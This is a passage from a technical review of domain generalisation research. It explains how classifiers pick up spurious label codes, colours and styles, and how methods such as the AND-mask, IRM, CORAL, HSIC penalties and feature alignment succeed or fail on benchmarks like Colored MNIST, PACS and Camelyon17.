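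In the worked example, suppose a linear classifier has weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ on the two code coordinates. Domain A's loss depends only on $w_1$, because $s_2$ is always 0 there. Changing $w_2$ from a large positive to a large negative number leaves A's loss the same but makes every answer in B go from right to wrong, so the inconsistency is very large. A solution that uses the spirals has low inconsistency, because its loss is the same in every domain whatever its parameters are.

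Ordinary training has no preference for the consistent solution, and the reason lies in how it combines the domains. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number per weight, giving the direction and rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Training averages the gradients of all examples and moves the weights the opposite way. With the common logistic loss, the losses in the example are

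$$L_A=\log(1+e^{-w_1}),\qquad L_B=\log(1+e^{-w_2}).$$

At $w=(0,0)$, the gradients are $(-\tfrac12,0)$ in A and $(0,-\tfrac12)$ in B. Their average is $(-\tfrac14,-\tfrac14)$, so one step of training raises both weights equally, towards the rule that adds $s_1$ and $s_2$. Training on either domain alone would not have led to that rule. Parascandolo and colleagues liken averaging to a logical OR, since it keeps a change to the weights if the change helps any domain.

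Suppose a third number, equal to $y$ in every domain, represents the object's shape. Its weight has a gradient of $-\tfrac12$ in both domains, so it grows twice as fast as the code weights. In this toy case, averaging would do no harm, because the shape weight would outweigh a reversed code. But no single weight can separate two spirals. A network has to adjust many weights together to do that, and by then the codes may already have brought the loss close to zero, leaving little gradient for learning anything else.

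### The AND-mask

Parascandolo and colleagues replace the OR with an AND. They compute the gradient separately for each of the $D$ training domains and keep a component only if enough domains agree on its sign. For weight $j$, the mask is

$$m_j=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\Big|\sum_{e=1}^{D}\operatorname{sign}\big([\nabla L_e]_j\big)\Big|\ \ge\ \tau D,\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the update uses $m\odot\nabla L$, the average gradient with the masked components set to zero. The threshold $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\tau=0$, this is ordinary training, and at $\tau=1$ all domains must agree. In between, at least $\tfrac{D}{2}(\tau+1)$ domains must share a sign, if no gradient is exactly zero. With ten domains and $\tau=0.6$, that means eight.

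In the three-weight example with $\tau=1$, the signs for the first code weight are −1 in A and 0 in B. Their sum has an absolute value of 1, below the required 2, so the mask blocks the update. It blocks the update to the second code weight for the same reason. The shape weight has a sign of −1 in both domains, which sum to −2, so its update passes.

In the full dataset, each domain's code has a random sign on every coordinate. For a linear classifier starting from zero, all 32 domains agree on a given code weight with probability $2\times 2^{-32}$, about one in two billion. Parascandolo and colleagues prove a more general version for random gradients. As the number of domains $D$ grows, the expected squared length of the average gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/D$. With the mask, it shrinks exponentially, at least as fast as $1/c^{D}$ for some $c$ between 1 and 2, provided the mask requires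 more than a bare majority of domains to agree.

They also measured the gradients of untrained networks on the spiral data. They shuffled the spiral coordinates among examples to leave only the learning signal from the codes, and shuffled the codes to leave only the signal from the spirals. Without a mask, the average gradient had a correlation of about 0.4 with the spiral signal, but the stronger code signal dominated. As they raised the threshold, the code signal weakened, and near $\tau=1$ most of the remaining components carried some signal from the spirals.

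The AND-mask was the only method in the experiment to reach perfect test accuracy, and it worked most reliably with a penalty on large weights. The mask prevents a network from learning the codes, but some neurons respond to the codes by chance because the network starts with random weights. The penalty shrinks the weights that cause this response.

Parascandolo and colleagues ran two further experiments on other data. In the first, they gave random labels to the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and treated each image as its own domain. An ordinary network memorised the labels, but a network trained with a slightly raised threshold did not. With the true labels, both networks learned to classify new images. In the second, they trained networks to imitate a skilled player on 64 levels of CoinRun, a video game, and the masked version did this better on new levels. These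 results support the general idea, though neither dataset contains a label code that the researchers built in and could check.

### How the AND-mask did on later benchmarks

The AND-mask has shown no advantage over ERM on standard benchmarks. In *SAND-mask*, Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2021) ran it on DomainBed's seven datasets, choosing the settings by accuracy on the training domains. It averaged 65.5%, compared with 66.6% for ERM. On Rotated MNIST, it scored 97.6% and ERM scored 98.0%.

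They trace its weaknesses to what they call dead zones. If all $D$ domains must agree, a weight can change only when its gradients are all positive or all negative, which is two of the $2^D$ possible sign patterns. With the five training angles of Rotated MNIST, that is 2 patterns out of 32. The method gets out of these zones through momentum, a standard training technique that carries part of earlier updates into the current one. Without momentum, it failed on the spirals. It was also sensitive to the initial weights and to noise in the spiral coordinates. The mask counts only signs, so a tiny gradient that noise has pushed from positive to negative can block an update on which all the other domains strongly agree.

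Their replacement, the SAND-mask, also takes the sizes of the gradients into account and reduces updates gradually instead of switching them off. It did worse than the AND-mask on a version of the spiral dataset with 16 domains:

| Method | Test accuracy, settings chosen on the training domains | Test accuracy, settings chosen on the test domain |
|---|---:|---:|
| ERM | 45.8% | 94.2% |
| IRM | 54.7% | 89.0% |
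| AND-mask | 88.0% | 97.3% |
| SAND-mask | 49.2% | 91.1% |

ERM's 94.2% is surprising because no ordinary network beat chance in the original experiment. The two experiments differ in the number of domains and in the search for settings, but Shahtalebi and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Their result shows that plain averaging can learn the spirals with some settings. Accuracy on the training domains did not help find those settings, because a network that reads the codes does just as well there. The AND-mask's advantage in this table is that it relies much less on the test domain.

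The mask's performance also depends on how the input is laid out. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) tested it on small linear problems with separate invariant and spurious coordinates. On one problem, the mask came close to the best possible error once the domains outnumbered the spurious dimensions by about one. With that many domains, the equations $w\cdot c_e=1$ outnumber the unknowns, so no linear rule can treat random codes identically in every domain. When the researchers scrambled the input so that each coordinate mixed invariant and spurious information, the AND-mask's performance collapsed, while IRM's did not. A likely reason is that the mask judges each weight separately, and after scrambling every weight acts on both kinds of information. In an image of a coloured digit, the same pixels carry shape and colour, so the layout is already at least partly scrambled.

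*Era Splitting* (DeLise, 2024) adapted the idea to decision trees, which classify data by a sequence of yes-or-no splits. The method chooses splits that work in every period of the data rather than on the pooled data. DeLise reports that it outperformed standard tree methods on stock-market data.

### Colored MNIST: a code that is sometimes wrong

Colored MNIST has a different kind of shortcut, though it looks like the same test with real digits. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built it in three steps in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. First, they gave each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for 5 to 9. They then flipped this label with probability 0.25 to get the final label. Finally, they chose a colour to match the final label, red for 1 and green for 0, and swapped it with probability 0.2 in one training domain, 0.1 in the other, and 0.9 in the test domain.

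A rule that uses only colour is right for 80% of the images in one training domain and 90% in the other, or 85% overall, but for only 10% of the test images. A rule that uses only shape can't exceed 75% in any domain, because a quarter of the labels don't match the shape. When the two cues disagree in training, colour is more likely to be right, so the most accurate rule for the training images always follows colour.

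| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Colour only (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Shape only (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

ERM's training accuracy is above the 85% that any general rule could reach, so the network must also have memorised some individual images.

Both the spirals' codes and these colours fail at test time, but they behave differently in the training data. A label code is always right in training, but its meaning changes between domains, so a network has to combine several codes. In Colored MNIST, a red digit is probably 5 to 9 in both training domains, so one simple rule covers them and only its reliability varies. IRM uses this variation, since the best prediction gives a red digit an 80% chance of being 5 to 9 in one domain and a 90% chance in the other.

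The AND-mask cannot use this clue. Both training domains favour a larger weight on red, so their gradients have the same sign and the mask lets the update through. This is consistent with its average accuracy of 51.3% on DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST, compared with 51.5% for ERM.

Those averages combine very uneven scores, one for each of the three domains that DomainBed holds out in turn. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) lists ERM's accuracy as 71.8% on the domain where colour matches the label 90% of the time, 72.8% on the 80% domain and 10.0% on the 10% domain. With the 80% domain held out, colour matches the label in 90% of one training domain and 10% of the other. That averages to 50%, so the network has to use shape. With the 10% domain held out, the network scores exactly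 what a rule using only colour would.

### When the domain predicts the class

A benchmark can reveal the label even without a code in the image. If a class appears in only some of the domains, a model can narrow down the label by recognising the domain. The previous section's argument about undoing the transformation assumed that base images are assigned to domains at random. Class-wise domain shift, in which different classes come from different domains, violates that assumption.

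Sivaprasad and colleagues showed how strong the effect can be, using two styles from PACS. A network trained only on art paintings of all seven classes classified 61.67% of sketches correctly. They then replaced the giraffe paintings with giraffe sketches and trained another network. It labelled every test sketch a giraffe, so its accuracy was only 13%, the share of giraffes in the test set. The giraffes were the only sketches in its training data, so style alone was enough to identify them. Accuracy fell even though the change had brought the training data closer to the test data, from 147.50 to 95.96 by a standard measure of distance between image collections.

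Accuracy recovered as they took more classes from the sketches. It was 55.7% with elephants added, 73.88% with dogs as well, and 96.5% with six of the seven classes. Some of this recovery is expected, since the network had by then trained on sketches of most classes. But that alone doesn't explain the jump from 13% to 55.7% after adding one class. Once two classes share a style, the network has to learn something other than style to separate them.

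The same researchers turned this into a benchmark by holding out one randomly chosen domain for each class. PACS has four domains and seven classes, so there are $4^7=16{,}384$ ways to do this. ERM scored 79.6% on PACS even though the network saw every style in training, compared with 89.11% in the usual test on an entirely unseen style. On Rotated MNIST, it scored 99.8%. Only one of the six angles is missing for each digit, so the angle is a weak clue to which digit an image shows. The small convolutional differences between rotated copies of a digit may also be easier to generalize across than the differences between a photograph and a sketch.

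*Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) combines uneven class sizes with colour codes in Colored MNIST Plus, a variant of Colored MNIST. One class makes up 90% of the first training domain and 10% of the second. That class is mostly green in the first and mostly blue in the second, while the other class is mostly red in both. In the test domain, the classes are equally common and the colours are largely reversed. As in the original Colored MNIST, a quarter of the labels are flipped.

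At one of the stronger settings, where each of these colours appears with probability 0.9, a colour-only rule scores 92.5% on the training domains and 20% on the test domain. A rule that infers the domain from the colour and then names that domain's more common class scores 88.3% in training and 35% on the test domain. A shape-only rule again scores 75% on both. On the test domain, ERM reached 24.6% and IRM 49.3%, while a network given greyscale images reached 73.6%. Balancing the classes within each domain did not fix IRM's poor test performance. Balancing reduces the domain-only rule to 50%, but the colour-only rule still scores 92.5% in training.

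Salaudeen and Koyejo tested what happens when the link between style and class reverses. They grouped the PACS classes into "urban" (dog, guitar, house and person) and "non-urban" (elephant, giraffe and horse). In one domain, the urban images are cartoons and the non-urban ones are art paintings. A second domain swaps the styles, and a third contains only photographs. ERM scored 31.2% with the first domain held out and 42.8% with the second held out, both below the 50% expected by chance. When they held out the photographs, the training data contained both pairings, so style no longer predicted the class, and ERM scored 97.6%. Photographs may be easier to classify, but that would not explain the below-chance scores on the other two domains.

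## Do losses that reward invariance prevent the shortcut?

When ordinary training pools several domains, nothing in its loss favours an invariant solution. Researchers therefore add a penalty that grows when a network treats the training domains differently. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of an image $x$, $w$ the classifier on top of them, and $L_e$ the average classification loss in domain $e$. With $D$ training domains, most of these methods minimise

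$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{e=1}^{D}L_e(w\circ\phi)+\lambda\,\Omega(\phi),$$

where $\Omega$ measures how far the features are from being invariant and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Losses that reward invariance cannot rule out the shortcut by themselves, because they are computed only on images from the training domains. On those images, a network that undoes five known rotations gives the same output as one that can handle any rotation. In some experiments, such a loss has still steered training towards learning shape.

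### The main losses

Domain-adversarial training adds a second classifier, $q$, which learns to name the domain from the features. The penalty is the score of the best such classifier,

$$\Omega_{\text{adv}}(\phi)=\max_q\ \frac{1}{D}\sum_{e=1}^{D}\mathbb E_e\big[\log q(e\mid\phi(x))\big],$$

where $\mathbb E_e$ is the average over images in domain $e$. A domain classifier that is always certain and right scores 0. If the features contain no information about the domain, it can do no better than give each domain a probability of $1/D$. That scores $-\log D$, the lowest value the penalty can take. In practice, both parts train at once, and the feature extractor receives the domain classifier's gradients with their sign reversed.

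CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares summary statistics. If $\mu_e$ is the mean of the features in domain $e$ and $C_e$ is their covariance matrix, a common version uses

$$\Omega_{\text{CORAL}}(\phi)=\sum_{e<e'}\Big(\|\mu_e-\mu_{e'}\|^2+\|C_e-C_{e'}\|_F^2\Big).$$

The second term sums the squared differences between corresponding entries of the two matrices. The penalty is zero when every feature has the same average and spread, and every pair of features has the same correlation, in all domains. The distributions may still differ in other ways.

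The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, measures whether two quantities depend on each other in any way. For $n$ images, its usual estimate is

$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH).$$

The entry $K_{ij}$ is large when images $i$ and $j$ have similar features, and $L_{ij}$ is large when they come from the same domain. The matrix $H$ subtracts averages, so only differences from the typical similarity count. HSIC is high if images from the same domain tend to have similar features, and close to zero if the features are independent of the domain.

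Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift*, attach the label to the features before measuring dependence. They minimise

$$\mathbb E\big[-\log p(y\mid\phi(x))\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{HSIC}\big(c,[\phi(x),y]\big),$$

where $c$ is the known variable behind the shift, such as the index of a digit's colour. The label matters when each colour belongs to a single digit. Features that identify the digit then also narrow down the colour, so a penalty on $\mathrm{HSIC}(c,\phi(x))$ alone would punish a network for knowing the right answer.

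Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) does not ask for features with the same distribution everywhere. It asks for features on which a single classifier is the best one in every domain:

$$\min_{\phi,w}\ \sum_{e}L_e(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}L_e(\bar w\circ\phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

This problem is hard to solve because each constraint contains its own optimisation. The practical version, IRMv1, lets $\phi$ output the prediction itself and multiplies it by a number $w$ that stays at 1:

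$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{e}\left(L_e(\phi)+\lambda\left|\frac{d}{dw}L_e(w\,\phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right|^2\right).$$

If making all predictions in a domain slightly more or less confident would lower the loss there, the derivative is not zero and the network is penalized.

Paired losses compare two versions of the same base image. The simplest, which Nguyen and colleagues use, is the squared distance between their features,

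$$\Omega_{\text{pair}}(\phi)=\mathbb E\,\big\|\phi(T_e(u))-\phi(T_{e'}(u))\big\|^2.$$

If each base image appears in only one domain, a researcher has to create a version of it in a second domain. Nguyen and colleagues do this with StarGAN, a network that learns to convert images from one domain to another.

A contrastive loss also pushes apart the features of different base images. With a similarity measure $s$ and a constant $\tau$, the loss for image $i$ in a batch is

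$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(s(\phi(T_e(u_i)),\phi(T_{e'}(u_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(s(\phi(T_e(u_i)),\phi(T_{e'}(u_j)))/\tau\big)}.$$

It is low when the two versions of image $i$ are much more similar to each other than either is to other images.

### Why undoing the transformation satisfies every loss

Suppose a network undoes each training transformation and then calculates features of the base image with some function $h$. On the training domains, its features are $\phi(x)=h(T_e^{-1}(x))$, so for every base image $u$,

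$$\phi(T_e(u))=h\big(T_e^{-1}(T_e(u))\big)=h(u).$$

The domain has dropped out. If the benchmark's maker assigned base images to domains at random, $u$ and its label have the same distribution in every domain, and so do $h(u)$ and the label. All the penalties are then as low as they can be:

- In domain-adversarial training, the second classifier can only guess, and the penalty is $-\log D$.
- The means and covariances agree, so the CORAL penalty is zero.
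- The features and the label are together independent of the domain, so HSIC is zero apart from sampling noise.
- The features predict the label in the same way everywhere, so one classifier is the best in every domain. Once training has found it, the IRMv1 derivative is zero in each domain.
- In the paired loss, the distance is $\|h(u)-h(u)\|^2=0$.
- In the contrastive loss, the two versions of an image have identical features. The loss can be as low as $h$ allows, since $h$ may keep as much detail about each image as a truly invariant network does.

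These losses do not restrict $\phi$ on images with a new transformation $T$. A network trained on digits rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees could give any features to a digit rotated by 180 degrees without changing the loss.

This network and a truly invariant one, whose features are $h(u)$ under every transformation, produce the same features for every training image. Any loss that depends only on the features, labels and domain names of those images therefore has the same value for both networks, whatever its formula or weight. If class frequencies differ between domains, the adversarial and CORAL penalties may be above their minimum, but by the same amount for both networks.

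The argument does not cover methods that use something other than the features, such as the gradients behind the AND-mask, or methods that add images from outside the training domains. A theorem by Nguyen and colleagues illustrates the second case. They prove that if the features stay the same under the maps between two domains, then the features have the same distribution and the same relation to the label in both. They expect such features to be more robust to other transformations too, but the theorem does not cover domains that the maps do not connect.

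### A looked-up label code

A label code gives almost the same result. In the earlier two-domain example, the feature $z=s_1+s_2$ equals the label $y$ in both domains. A network could do the same with many codes by looking up each code's class in a stored table.

If the class proportions are the same in every domain, then so is the distribution of $z$, and $z$ satisfies CORAL just as it satisfied domain-adversarial training. Within a class, $z$ is constant, so its HSIC with the domain is zero. It also satisfies IRM, because predicting $z$ is the best classifier in every domain. In the paired loss, the two versions of an image carry different codes for the same class, so the distance between their features is $\|y-y\|^2=0$.

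The contrastive loss is an exception. If $z$ is the only feature, the network represents all images of a class identically, so it can't identify the partner of image $i$ among them. To lower the loss, it has to encode some other details of the image. But it can encode these alongside $z$, and the classifier on top can still use only $z$.

The argument shows that the losses cannot distinguish the two solutions once a network has reached either one, but a penalty could still affect which one training reaches first. For example, while a network is learning to read colours, its features may briefly differ between domains, and a penalty would then discourage the use of colour but not shape.

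### Coloured digits: delaying the shortcut

The 2020 experiments by Galstyan and colleagues show such an effect. They used only the digits 5, 6 and 9, and defined each "colour" as a list of 50 random values between 0 and 1 instead of the usual three numbers. To colour a digit, they copied the grey picture into 50 channels, subtracted 0.5 from every pixel and multiplied each channel by one of the values. Each digit had two colours in training.

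A simple invariant solution for these images is to average the 50 channels. This gives the grey picture multiplied by the average of the 50 values. For random colours, that average is nearly always between 0.4 and 0.6, so the picture's contrast varies only a little.

Galstyan and colleagues tested each network on new images in the training colours, on images in entirely new colours, and on images whose training colours had been swapped between digits. An ordinary convolutional network scored 100% on the familiar colours but always did worse than chance on the swapped ones. With the HSIC penalty, training had two phases. The network first reached up to 95% accuracy on all three tests, which it could only do by using shape. Later it began to rely on colour as well, and its accuracy rose to 100% on familiar colours but fell on the other two tests. Stronger penalties and smaller training steps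 prolonged the first phase, and in some runs the second phase had not begun after 100 passes through the data.

This is what the argument about the losses would lead one to expect. The penalty made colour slower to learn, but did not make it a worse solution in the end. Stopping at the right moment is therefore important, and the familiar colours do not reveal when that is:

| How the researchers chose the network | Familiar colours | New colours | Swapped colours |
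|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best accuracy on familiar colours | 100% | 79.8% | 34.3% |
| Best accuracy on new colours | 96.0% | 96.4% | 95.9% |

Guessing gives 33%.

IRM did no better than ERM on a two-digit version of the task. Galstyan and colleagues tried dividing the training data into four domains, each with a single colour per digit, and into two domains that contained all the colours in different proportions, 60:40 and 40:60. In both arrangements, each colour belonged to only one digit, so colour alone identified the digit in every training image and the IRM penalty had nothing to correct. A network trained on greyscale images solved the task perfectly.

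### Where the error on a new domain comes from

*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt the coloured digits as a multi-domain benchmark. It split the images into five equal domains and gave each domain its own three colours, one per digit. Each colour was a random list of 50 numbers. Three domains were used for training, one for validation and one for testing, with about 1,200 images in each. The paper compared ERM with HSIC, CORAL, domain-adversarial training and IRM, as well as GroupDRO, which minimises the loss in the worst training domain, and spectral decoupling, which penalises overconfident predictions.

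To find out why a network fails, they divide its error on an unseen domain into four parts. They freeze the features and measure four error rates:

- $e'_0$ is the network's error on new images from the training domains.
- $e'_1$ is the error on the unseen domain of the best linear classifier for that domain, which the researchers fit with its labels.
- $e'_2$ is the error on the unseen domain of a linear classifier that they fit to the training domains and the unseen domain together.
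- $e'_3$ is the error on the unseen domain of the classifier that the network actually learned.

The parts are the steps from each error rate to the next:

$$e'_3=\underbrace{e'_0}_{\text{underfitting}}+\underbrace{(e'_1-e'_0)}_{\text{inseparability}}+\underbrace{(e'_2-e'_1)}_{\text{misalignment}}+\underbrace{(e'_3-e'_2)}_{\text{classifier non-invariance}}.$$

Suppose the four error rates are 0.02, 0.05, 0.35 and 0.85 (invented numbers). The network has learned the training domains, with an error of 0.02, and its features still separate the classes in the new domain, with only 0.03 more error. But the new domain's features are in the wrong place for a shared classifier, which adds 0.30, and the classifier the network learned does not suit them, which adds another 0.50.

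The researchers measure invariance in a similar way. They train a linear classifier to predict the domain from the features, then subtract the accuracy of guessing from the classifier's accuracy. They do this once with only the training domains and once with an unseen domain included.

On the coloured digits, every method learned features that were invariant across the training domains, including ERM, which has no invariance penalty. The unseen domain was still easy to tell apart from the training domains. Error on the validation domain was usually above 0.8, worse than the 0.67 expected from guessing among three digits. Nearly all of the error was misalignment or classifier non-invariance.

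If a network trained with ERM has learned to map nine colours to three answers, its features are already much the same in each training domain, so adding an invariance penalty has little effect.

The experiment has only one validation domain, so an error above 0.8 does not show that networks like these would do worse than chance on most new domains. A network that classifies by colour gives a single answer for each of the three new colours. If each answer has a one-in-three chance of being right, all three are wrong in $(2/3)^3$, or about 30%, of random domains. The low inseparability does not show that the features kept the shapes, either. Each digit also has its own colour in the new domain, so a linear classifier with access to the labels could separate the digits by colour alone.

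HSIC was the one exception. As its weight approached 1, the features became invariant across all domains, including the unseen one, and test error fell to 0.09, the same as training error. At a weight of 0.1, test error never fell below 0.7. Weights well above 1 made the features collapse, so the network could no longer fit even the training domains.

So a penalty can lead a network to the invariant solution even on a benchmark where both solutions satisfy the penalty. The two phases in the 2020 experiments suggest a possible explanation. Training lasted only 10 passes through the data here, and with a fairly strong penalty it may have ended after the network learned the shapes but before it learned the colours. Galstyan and colleagues did not test this explanation. CORAL and domain-adversarial training, which aim for a similar invariance, did not lead to the invariant solution at any weight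 from 0.1 to 15. IRM was hard to train, and for many settings its loss stopped being a valid number early on.

According to a theorem in the same work, a network makes no errors on an unseen domain if it makes none on the training domains and the features of each class have the same distribution in the training domains and the unseen one. A penalty can make these distributions match among the training domains, but whether they also match in a new domain is an open question that the benchmark is supposed to answer.

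### A different failure on hospital images

The same researchers also studied Camelyon17, a set of 450,000 small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. Each hospital is a domain, and the task is to decide whether an image contains tumour tissue. The differences between hospitals are not fixed transformations, and no colour code reveals the answer.

Here, the methods' features were about as invariant across the training and validation hospitals as across the training hospitals alone, but error was not low, and more invariance was not associated with less error. For the better networks, the largest part of the error was inseparability, so even a linear classifier fitted to the new hospital's labels made many mistakes. During training, features became more invariant after the first few passes through the data, and their quality on the new hospitals then varied widely from one moment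 to the next.

Galstyan and colleagues suspected that training was discarding useful information. They froze the features of a network already trained on ordinary photographs and trained only a linear classifier on them. The hospitals were easy to tell apart in these features.

| Features | Training method | Error, validation hospital | Error, test hospital |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Learned from scratch | ERM | 0.164 | 0.287 |
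| Frozen | ERM | 0.138 | 0.077 |
| Frozen | ERM without a penalty on large weights | 0.097 | 0.070 |
| Frozen | Spectral decoupling | 0.111 | 0.070 |
| Frozen | GroupDRO | 0.140 | 0.078 |
| Frozen | IRM | 0.147 | 0.081 |

Features that differ between domains can therefore work well on a new domain. The comparison with training from scratch is not entirely fair, because the frozen network is a different kind of network and had already been trained on a large collection of photographs. Galstyan and colleagues say that the causal link between invariance and poor features is unclear. However, the rows with a frozen network differ only in how the classifier was trained, and among them IRM has the highest error at both hospitals.

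### Rotated digits with a misleading white bar

Matching the distribution of features is risky if it ignores the labels. Nguyen and colleagues give an extreme example with two domains, whose points lie on circles of radius 2 and 3. Dividing each point by its distance from the centre puts both domains on a circle of radius 1, so the features have identical distributions. But if the classes occupy opposite parts of the two original circles, a classifier trained on one domain gets every answer wrong in the other.

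Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, tested this danger on the task of separating rotated digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The five training domains are rotated by −15, 0, 15, 30 and 45 degrees, and the target domain by 60 degrees. In one version, they also put a white bar in the bottom-left corner of some images. The bar appears on 90% of the higher digits and 10% of the lower digits in the domains at −15, 15 and 45 degrees, and the proportions are reversed in those at 0, 30 and 60 degrees.

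Their main alignment method matches the features of one training domain, the one at 45 degrees, to those of the target domain:

$$L_{45}(w\circ\phi)+\lambda\,\mathfrak D\big(P^{45}_{\phi(x)},\,P^{60}_{\phi(x)}\big),$$

where $\mathfrak D$ is a distance between two distributions. This requires images from the target domain, though not their labels, so it is domain adaptation rather than domain generalisation. The network trains on images that show it the new angle, and an inverse that works only for the training angles would no longer satisfy the penalty.

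The penalty in this loss can favor the bar over shape. If the two classes are equally common, half of the images have a bar at 45 degrees and half have one at 60 degrees. A feature that records only the bar has the same distribution in both domains, and it gives the right answer for 90% of the training images but only 10% of the target images. Shape features are likely to change somewhat between the two angles, so they can incur a larger penalty.

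The table also includes a simulation in which each input is 18 numbers instead of an image. Six keep the same relation to the label in every domain, six are shifted by a different amount in each domain, and six reverse their relation to the label between domains. The reversing numbers are the least noisy, so a model is most likely to rely on them.

| Method | Uses unlabelled target data | Rotation only | Rotation and bar | Simulation |
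|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM on one training domain | no | 96.9% | 87.8% | 58.9% |
| ERM on all training domains | no | 94.6% | 88.7% | 75.3% |
| Alignment of one training domain with the target | yes | 97.5% | 91.0% | 34.5% |
| Alignment of all domains with the target | yes | 95.7% | 92.8% | 82.0% |
| Alignment within each class, training domains only | no | 94.9% | 89.1% | 81.8% |
| IRM | no | 94.3% | 88.4% | 80.2% |
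| Joint alignment | yes | 97.3% | 93.5% | 85.4% |

Alignment performed well on rotation. With the bar, it still beat ERM on average, so it avoided the shortcut at the penalty strength the researchers chose. They warn that strong penalties, with $\lambda$ at 10 or 100, may lead the network to learn the bar. In the simulation, the same method scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. The simulation used a linear model whose largest weights were on the reversing numbers, which confirms that they caused the failure.

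Joint alignment is their repair. They first train a network to match features separately within each class across all the training domains:

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_eL_e(w\circ\phi)+\lambda\sum_{y}\sum_{e\neq e'}\mathfrak D\big(P^{e}_{\phi(x)\mid y},\,P^{e'}_{\phi(x)\mid y}\big),$$

leaving out constants. The bar fails this test because it is common among the higher digits in some domains and rare among them in others. The researchers then match the target domain to one training domain as before, but jointly with the features from this first step. Those features serve as a stand-in for the missing labels, so a feature that reverses its meaning no longer matches.

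The first network can also help to detect a failure without target labels. Let $f$ be any classifier and $g$ one that is invariant within each class. If the classes are equally common in both domains, Wu and colleagues prove that

$$\text{err}_{\text{target}}(f)\ \ge\ \text{err}_{\text{train}}(f)+\text{dis}_{\text{target}}(f,g)-\text{dis}_{\text{train}}(f,g)-2\,\text{err}_{\text{train}}(g),$$

where $\text{dis}$ is the share of images on which $f$ and $g$ disagree. Suppose both classifiers make 1% errors in training and disagree on 1% of the training images but 40% of the target images. Then $f$ must be wrong on at least 38% of the target images. The bound was close to the true accuracy for the digits with bars but too loose to be useful in the simulation, where $g$ was right only about 80% of the time. It also assumes that $g$ is still invariant in the target domain. If $g$ merely undoes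 the training rotations, the guarantee is lost.

Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, still list misleading correlations and scarce target data as the two situations where alignment often fails. Their method fits a classifier for each training domain, then trains a network to do well on the worst mixture of these classifiers' predictions, while allowing the target images to vary slightly. It did substantially better than existing methods on several datasets, including Colored MNIST. But all the classifiers use features from one network trained on the pooled training data. If that network has kept only label codes, no mixture of the classifiers can recover the shapes.

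### The limits of invariant risk minimisation

Another weakness of IRM is that its practical penalty is much less strict than the condition it replaces. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues demonstrate this in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) with a two-bit model of Colored MNIST. The label is +1 or −1. One bit represents shape and differs from the label 10% of the time in every domain. The other represents colour and differs from the label 20% of the time in one training domain, 25% in the other and 90% in the test domain.

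With half the squared error as the loss, the best solutions for the three methods score as follows:

| Method | Loss, colour wrong 20% | Loss, colour wrong 25% | Loss, colour wrong 90% (test) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Full IRM ignores colour, as intended, but the practical version does worse than ERM. With squared loss, the derivative that the practical version penalises is zero in a domain when the average of $f(x)^2$ equals the average of $f(x)\,y$. A predictor that uses colour can satisfy this single equation in both domains. Kamath and colleagues give a solution that predicts ±0.956 when shape and colour agree and ±0.294 when they disagree, which makes both averages about 0.698 in the first domain and 0.665 in the second. This predictor is not invariant. When shape and colour are both +1,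 the average label is 0.946 in one domain and 0.929 in the other, so no single prediction is best in both.

All three solutions use shape to decide between +1 and −1, so they have the same accuracy and differ only in confidence. The example shows that the practical penalty can select the wrong predictor, but not that this would lower accuracy here. Kamath and colleagues prove that even infinitely many training domains would not always fix the problem.

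Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study a more general model in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. Each example has some invariant features, whose relation to the label is fixed, and $d$ other features, whose averages depend on both the label and the domain. The network receives a mixture of all of them. For linear mixtures and linear features, they find that IRM recovers the best invariant predictor when there are more than $d$ training domains. With $d$ or fewer, it relies on the changing features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower training loss than the invariant one. The earlier rule that adds $s_1$ and $s_2$ is a simple case, with two domains and two code dimensions.

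Their result for non-linear networks resembles the argument about undoing. They construct a predictor that is almost identical to the invariant one on the training domains and nearly optimal under the IRM penalty. On domains far from the training ones, it gives the same answers as ERM on almost every example. If the relation between the changing features and the label is reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero. The same holds for several related losses, including one that penalises differences in loss between domains. As with undoing, the proof shows only that such a predictor exists, not that training will find it.

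Benchmarks with fixed transformations are an especially hard case for IRM. Kamath and colleagues point out that its condition compares domains only where their features overlap. If a feature value occurs in two domains, its average label must be the same in both. Suppose one domain has normal digits and another has digits with inverted brightness, so no image could belong to both. A network could then use the raw image as its features and meet the condition because there would be nothing to compare, so full IRM would reduce to ERM. In Colored MNIST, a red 7 can occur in either training domain, so the condition does constrain the network.

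Some researchers have tried to repair the loss. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes a counterpart called MRI. Where IRM requires the average label to be the same for each value of the prediction, MRI requires the average prediction to be the same for each label. On two versions of coloured digits, the test losses were:

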